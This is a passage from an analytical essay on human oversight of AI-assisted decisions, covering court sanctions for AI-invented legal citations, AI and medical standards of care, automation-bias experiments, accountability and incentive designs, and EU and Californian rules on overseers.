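
Courts can also remove lawyers from a case or bar them from representing clients. In November 2026 a Massachusetts federal judge refused to withdraw sanctions that included removing a lawyer from a case (Muyskens (2026), in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*). The same month, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it. Her submissions cited invented cases and real ones that contradicted her argument, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026).

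Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A copy from 8 May 2026 had 1,398. Vaquill (2026) reports that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. It grew by about five cases a day in both periods.

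These numbers overstate how often lawyers are at fault. Of the latest 50 entries in the May copy, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The amounts recorded against the lawyers ranged from $1,000 to $17,200. The list also can't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and the many filings in which AI caused no trouble.

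Using specialist software is not a defence. Magesh and co-authors found in a 2025 article that AI tools built for legal research invented material at rates of 17% to 33% (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Newer versions may do better, but several lawyers on Charlotin's list got into trouble after using such tools.

### When might doctors have to use AI?

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that her care fell below what a competent doctor would have provided, not just that the diagnosis was wrong. American courts have traditionally measured this by what doctors customarily do. In England, under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. Since 1997, however, English courts have been able to reject a professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

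As long as few radiologists use a particular AI tool, the law permits a radiologist to use it but doesn't expect her to. That can change without new legislation. As hospitals buy the tool and professional bodies recommend it, expert witnesses begin to testify that a competent radiologist would have used it. A radiologist who reads scans without it would then need a good reason.

Courts can also require a precaution before a profession or industry adopts it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device. Washington's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A young woman had lost much of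 her sight to glaucoma, and her eye doctors had followed the custom of not testing patients under 40 for it. The disease affected only about one in 25,000 people in that age group, but the test was cheap and harmless, so the court found the doctors negligent. Few other courts have followed *Helling*, though in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, also moved away from treating medical custom as decisive.

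Hand later suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose an AI check costs 10 dollars a scan and prevents one missed cancer in every 5,000 scans. If a missed cancer does 200,000 dollars of harm, the check prevents an average of 40 dollars of harm per scan. But if it also raises a false alarm on 5% of scans, each leading to 1,000 dollars of unnecessary tests, its full cost is 60 dollars per scan, and a careful radiologist could reasonably do without it. If a software update cuts false alarms to 1%, the full cost falls to 20 dollars and refusing to use the check becomes hard to defend. An update might therefore change the standard of care, perhaps before doctors or courts notice.

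Even if doctors had a duty to use the tool, they would not have to agree with it. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised doctors to be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation and to document their reasons for departing from one. This is better than asking for reasons only after an override, but overriding still involves more writing, which gives a doctor in a hurry a reason to agree. Mock jurors' harsher view of overrides gives her another.

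### Judgement or agreement?

| | Who has to understand the AI | Record that helps most | Does agreeing with the AI protect the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware director | Officers or experts, while the board learns its uses and limits | Minutes of what the board asked and why it decided | Largely, if the board had good reason to trust it |
| UK senior manager | Specialists, but she must know enough to challenge them | Test results, warnings and what she did about them | Only if she oversaw the system properly |
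| Lawyer | Nobody, if the lawyer checks each citation | Evidence that the lawyer read the cases | No |
| Doctor | The hospital tests it, and the doctor learns where it fails | A note of the clinical reasons | Only if a competent doctor could have agreed |

The rules are strictest where checking is easiest. Courts hold a lawyer responsible for citing a case that doesn't exist, because she can find out for certain whether it does. When a director approves a purchase, courts look at how she decided, since she can't know in advance whether it will pay off. This makes sense, but it gives the most protection to the people whose decisions are hardest to judge. A board that documents its trust in an AI system can make a bad purchase on the system's recommendation at little personal risk.

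British senior managers are unusual in that regulators look at how they ran a whole process. Suppose loan officers at the baker's bank follow the scoring system in 998 of every 1,000 cases. This could mean that the system is excellent, or that officers with four minutes per file never read the supermarket's letter. The executive could find out by having someone re-examine a sample of files without seeing the scores. That would also give her evidence of her oversight that doesn't depend on how often her staff agreed with the AI.

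Written reasons are weaker evidence of careful thought than they used to be, because a chatbot can produce them in seconds. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* answered a judge's questions about AI with a document that appeared to come from AI. A loan officer or director could likewise use AI to produce a memo or minutes that suggest more thought than went into the decision.

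## What leads people to override when they should, and only then?

To tell whether its staff use their judgement well, an organisation has to look at their errors as well as their written reasons. Staff can err by following a bad recommendation or by overriding a good one, and a remedy for one error can easily make the other more common.

In an illustrative case, a reviewer receives 100 AI recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. If she follows all 100, she makes 10 errors. If she overrides 10 but only four of those are wrong, she looks more independent but makes 12 errors, because she accepts six wrong recommendations and rejects six correct ones.

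### Answering for results or for reasoning

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of decades of research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguish between answering for outcomes and answering for the process of judgement. The loan officer answers for outcomes if her head of lending judges her by how many of her borrowers default. She answers for process if the head of lending asks what she read and how she weighed the supermarket's letter, regardless of what the baker did later.

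Outcomes depend partly on luck, and in lending they don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people generally weigh evidence more evenly when they are held accountable for how they make a decision, while being held accountable for its outcome can make them defend their past choices.

Accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants, they tend to go along with it. The bail judges who detained more people before an election presumably knew roughly what voters wanted. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that real audiences, such as managers and voters, are seldom unknown. But a head of lending could at least withhold any opinion on a loan until the officer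 has explained her decision.

### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how large the problem can be. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target and responding to events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that told them what to do. It failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction about another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

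Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted all six. They made these errors even though, on average, they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. Overall, they still responded correctly to more events than students without the aid, 88.7 compared with 83.7.

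In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability as a remedy in a similar simulated flight. They told some students that they would have to explain their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to explain. Students who had to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who had to explain nothing. This is encouraging, but both errors come from relying on the aid too much, and a remedy should also keep people from overriding the aid when it is right.

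It also suggests that organisations should be careful about what they hold people accountable for. naviHealth allegedly held its case managers accountable for how closely they kept to a prediction, which would push them towards the errors that accountability is supposed to prevent.

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulated modern cockpit had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have added little because most pilots already feel accountable for their passengers.

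Accountability may be most useful when the AI is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who had to account for their decisions.

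Telling people that they are responsible seems to do less than telling them what can go wrong. *Check the box!* reports an experiment in which 93 people used an AI system to select job applicants. On one task, people given no special instruction spent an average of 48 seconds on the detailed data behind the system's ratings. Those who had read that they were responsible for the decision spent 55 seconds, and those who had read that the system made errors spent 74. Times varied so much within each group that the seven-second difference between the first two means little. Reassurance may do even less, since Almog's attempt to reassure freelancers about their evaluator did not noticeably change how often they took the AI's advice.

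Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* followed more than 1,000 forecasters in a tournament over ten months, and found that answering for results can work better than Lerner and Tetlock's review implied. Researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for results became more accurate than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Answering for reasoning led people to share knowledge that was more useful to others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the reasoning-only group and shared knowledge better than the results-only group.

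Unlike forecasters and treasurers, who eventually learn the right answer to every question, loan officers don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A bank that judged officers mainly by defaults would teach them to refuse applicants. It could estimate how many good borrowers it was losing by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Otherwise, it probably has to judge officers' reasoning as well as their results.

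### When should the AI make no recommendation?

An organisation can also choose which cases the AI gives recommendations on. McLaughlin and Spiess, whose model includes a penalty for mistakes made by going against a recommendation, propose withholding recommendations in the cases where the algorithm is least certain. Without a recommendation to contradict, a judge can't get into trouble for contradicting it, so she makes full use of her own knowledge. She can also infer from the missing recommendation that the algorithm's risk estimate is middling.

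Their example of the bail judge, in which her number and the algorithm's together determine whether the defendant misbehaves, can be extended to show this. Suppose the algorithm recommends release if its number is below one third, detention if it is above two thirds, and nothing in between. With the same costs as before, the average loss to society per case is:

| | Judge does not fear blame | Judge fears blame | Judge never overrides a recommendation to detain |
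|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm always recommends release or detention | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| The algorithm recommends nothing in the middle third | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.139 |

Most of the improvement comes from having three possible messages instead of two, which carry more information and so help even a judge who doesn't fear blame make better decisions. The improvement grows with her fear of blame, from 0.063 in the first column to 0.080 in the last.

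Withholding looks worse if the judge would otherwise have seen the algorithm's exact number. In this example, a judge who saw both numbers would never make a mistake, so hiding the algorithm's number in the middle third would raise the average loss from zero to about 0.04. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that withholding a risk score destroys valuable information, but argue that it can still be worthwhile when the score contains little information and people overreact to it.

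For the baker's bank, with its cut-off of 10%, this might mean hiding every score between 7% and 13%. The officer would then have to rely on the supermarket's letter and the rest of the file, without knowing whether the system had put an applicant's risk at 7% or 13%. The bank would also have no recommendation to compare her decisions with, so it could not tell from its records whether she had improved on the system in the cases where her judgement mattered most.

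A related idea is to design recommendations around what people already do well. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, gave online participants 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each and varied the algorithm that advised them. The best algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. This result is uncommon. In a review of 53 studies that the paper cites, people working with an algorithm beat both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16. The paper also cites Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time.

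### Judging before looking

A simpler remedy is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. The recommendation then can't anchor her first view, but she can still use it to correct herself. The organisation can also use the record of what she would have done alone to check whether her later changes were improvements.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged whether several defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that gave them wrong assessments. RisCanvi, a risk assessment system used in Catalan prisons, inspired the experiment. Participants were less accurate when they saw the wrong assessment before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

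The AI's assessments were wrong by design, so the experiment measures how often people follow bad advice but not how often they reject good advice. People who have already given their own answer may be slower to change it when the AI is right, particularly if they worry about looking dependent on it. The Upwork freelancers answered first and then rejected good advice when an evaluator was watching. An employer who asks staff to answer first might therefore want to keep those answers out of appraisals. Mock jurors preferred radiologists to read a scan twice, which is much the same procedure but takes more time.

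### Paying people to think

All these remedies assume that people will make the effort to check. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, point out that a rational person may not, even if she knows that she is better than the AI. In their model, she accepts the AI's answer if

chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that she is right − cost of her effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

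Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and she would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer. The last term is then 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time, she accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. A bonus of 1.25 pence for each right answer she works out herself would raise that threshold to 80%, the same as her own accuracy.

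The researchers tested such bonuses on 180 Americans, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then either accepted its answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus for every image they classified correctly themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for classifying the image themselves, but only when the AI was unsure. The most anyone could earn was the same in each group.

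| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, where the AI usually beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| The same, where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

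Both bonuses led people to accept the AI's answer much less often, including where the AI was better than they were. The targeted bonus reduced acceptance more selectively, and the third group did best on the images where human judgement was most useful.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the effect on reliance. The third group was 1 percentage point more accurate overall than the first. Holstein and colleagues report this as highly significant, but a difference that small between two groups of 60 people would normally be well within chance, and their result depends on an unusual method of weighting the participants. Even the 7.4-point gain where people usually beat the AI is modest compared with how much individuals varied.

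The third group also completed fewer images, partly because they found the task more demanding. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 16.3 right answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with a bonus on every image and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus therefore led to the highest accuracy but the fewest right answers. That might suit a hospital that can take more time over each scan, but it might not suit an office with a fixed number of staff and a growing pile of applications.

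To collect the bonus, some participants chose to solve the task but then entered the answer the AI had just given them. People in the second group chose to solve the task and gave the AI's answer on 45% of images, compared with 32% in the third group and 17% in the first. Many of them may have agreed with the AI, but several wrote that they copied it for the money. A bank that rewarded officers for independent reviews should expect some of them to copy the AI's recommendation and present it as their own judgement.

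### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 14 deals mainly with design, and requires the vendor, which the act calls the provider, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name.

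Article 26 covers the deployer. If the baker's bank were in the EU, it would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to use the system according to the vendor's instructions, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the baker that it was using such a system to help decide about him.

These articles cover formal authority and some of the conditions for real authority, but they set no minimum time per file. A bank could train its officer, give her the power to override and still allow her only four minutes per file, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. The only bias Article 14 mentions is relying on AI too much. An officer who rejected every good recommendation would not show that bias, though her bank might reasonably doubt her competence.

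The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Platform Work Directive, Directive 2024/2831, goes further in one respect. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and to give them the authority to override automated decisions. It protects these overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing that job. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or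 close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

This protection addresses the career pressure that can stop people from overriding. If a delivery company sacked an overseer for reinstating too many couriers, she would have a legal claim. But her claim would be complicated if the company also gave a reason unrelated to the algorithm, as naviHealth did when it dismissed Lynch. The protection also covers only people whose function is oversight at a platform, so it would not help a loan officer who overrides a score at a bank.

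### California and the single click

In September 2026 California adopted a law against letting AI alone decide whether to dismiss a worker. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that contained a similar ban and would also have required employers to tell workers about the automated systems they used.

A ban on fully automated dismissals rules out the worst case, in which nobody reviews a dismissal before it happens, but it does less to stop a manager from spending 30 seconds on a recommendation and clicking to confirm it. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court avoided this problem by asking how strongly the bank relied on the credit score, rather than whether a person was involved. A quick confirmation is less likely to satisfy that test, but the test is also more difficult for an employer to apply in advance.

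### Green's objection

Such laws may do harm if people can't do what the laws require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. He argued that the evidence shows people mostly can't do this job. They follow bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably correct for bias.

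If Green is right, oversight makes a flawed system look safe without making it safe, so agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it, which is how Elish's moral crumple zone works. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review and reject the agency's case.

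Later writing supports his account of the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, describes incidents in which users did not notice or correct an AI system's failure. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, scarce time and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance, which becomes the rational choice for the reviewer. On that view, training reviewers to resist automation bias would not address the cause.

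Defenders of human oversight can reply that some people oversee algorithms well. About 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and staff who screened reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania reduced the racial disparity that their own algorithm alone would have produced. Green could answer that a policy has to work with the staff an agency has, and that the courts could not have identified the better judges by how often they overrode the algorithm.

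A second reply, that removing the person can be worse, doesn't really answer Green's objection. Robodebt did take staff out of the process, and the scheme went on issuing false debts for years. But Green would expect an agency that can't supervise an algorithm not to use it, so by his standard Robodebt should never have started.

The better reply is that an organisation can measure whether oversight works. Airports already do something like this when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A bank could slip files with known answers into an officer's queue, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones, and count how often the officer overrides the right ones or accepts the wrong ones. This reply largely accepts Green's demand for evidence but rejects the view that people will generally fail the test. His demand could also delay a useful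 algorithm for years while the agency waited for proof that its overseers are effective and went on making worse decisions. It would be fairer to compare the algorithm and its overseers with what the agency does now than with a perfect system.

### One reviewer and 100 recommendations

The reviewer whose 100 recommendations include 10 wrong ones has 200 minutes to review them. A proper check takes 10 minutes, so she has time to check 20, and she follows the recommendations she doesn't check. If she sees the recommendation first, she overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations she checks and 5% of the right ones. If she records her own judgement first, those figures rise to 90% and 10%. The 20 least certain recommendations include six of the 10 wrong ones. The table shows how many errors she would make on average.

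| What she does | Bad recommendations followed | Good recommendations overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Glances at all 100 for two minutes each, and is right 70% of the time | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Checks 20 at random, seeing the recommendation first | 8.8 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| Checks the 20 least certain, seeing the recommendation first | 6.4 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Checks the 20 least certain, judging first | 4.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
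| The same, but fear of blame stops half her overrides | 7.3 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Has twice the time and checks the 40 least certain, judging first | 2.8 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

If the reviewer had to check every case and overrode the AI whenever she disagreed, she would catch seven of the 10 wrong recommendations but also reject 27 good ones, which would do far more harm than good. Paying her for each override would have much the same effect.

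Choosing which cases to check helps the reviewer more than anything else she can do in 200 minutes. Judging a case before she sees the recommendation also helps, but only on the uncertain cases. If she did this on 20 random cases, 10 errors would remain, the same as if she had checked none. Withholding the recommendation in the uncertain cases would force her to judge first, but she could not then use it to correct her own mistakes.

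Targeted checking had prevented four errors, but fear of blame brings two of them back. Protecting overseers from blame would therefore prevent roughly two errors here, if the overseer believes in the protection.

In the last row, the 40 least certain cases are assumed to contain eight of the wrong recommendations. Doubling her time doesn't reduce the total, because she finds fewer wrong recommendations among the extra cases and rejects more good ones. The extra time is still worthwhile if following a bad recommendation does more harm than overriding a good one. If it did three times as much harm, the extra time would cut the total harm by about a quarter.

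The system is fairly confident about four of its wrong recommendations, so she never sees them when she checks only the 20 targeted cases. Better pay, training or legal protection would not change that. To find and fix such errors, her employer needs to have someone check a random sample of the confident cases too, and to pass what it learns to the people who can repair the system.
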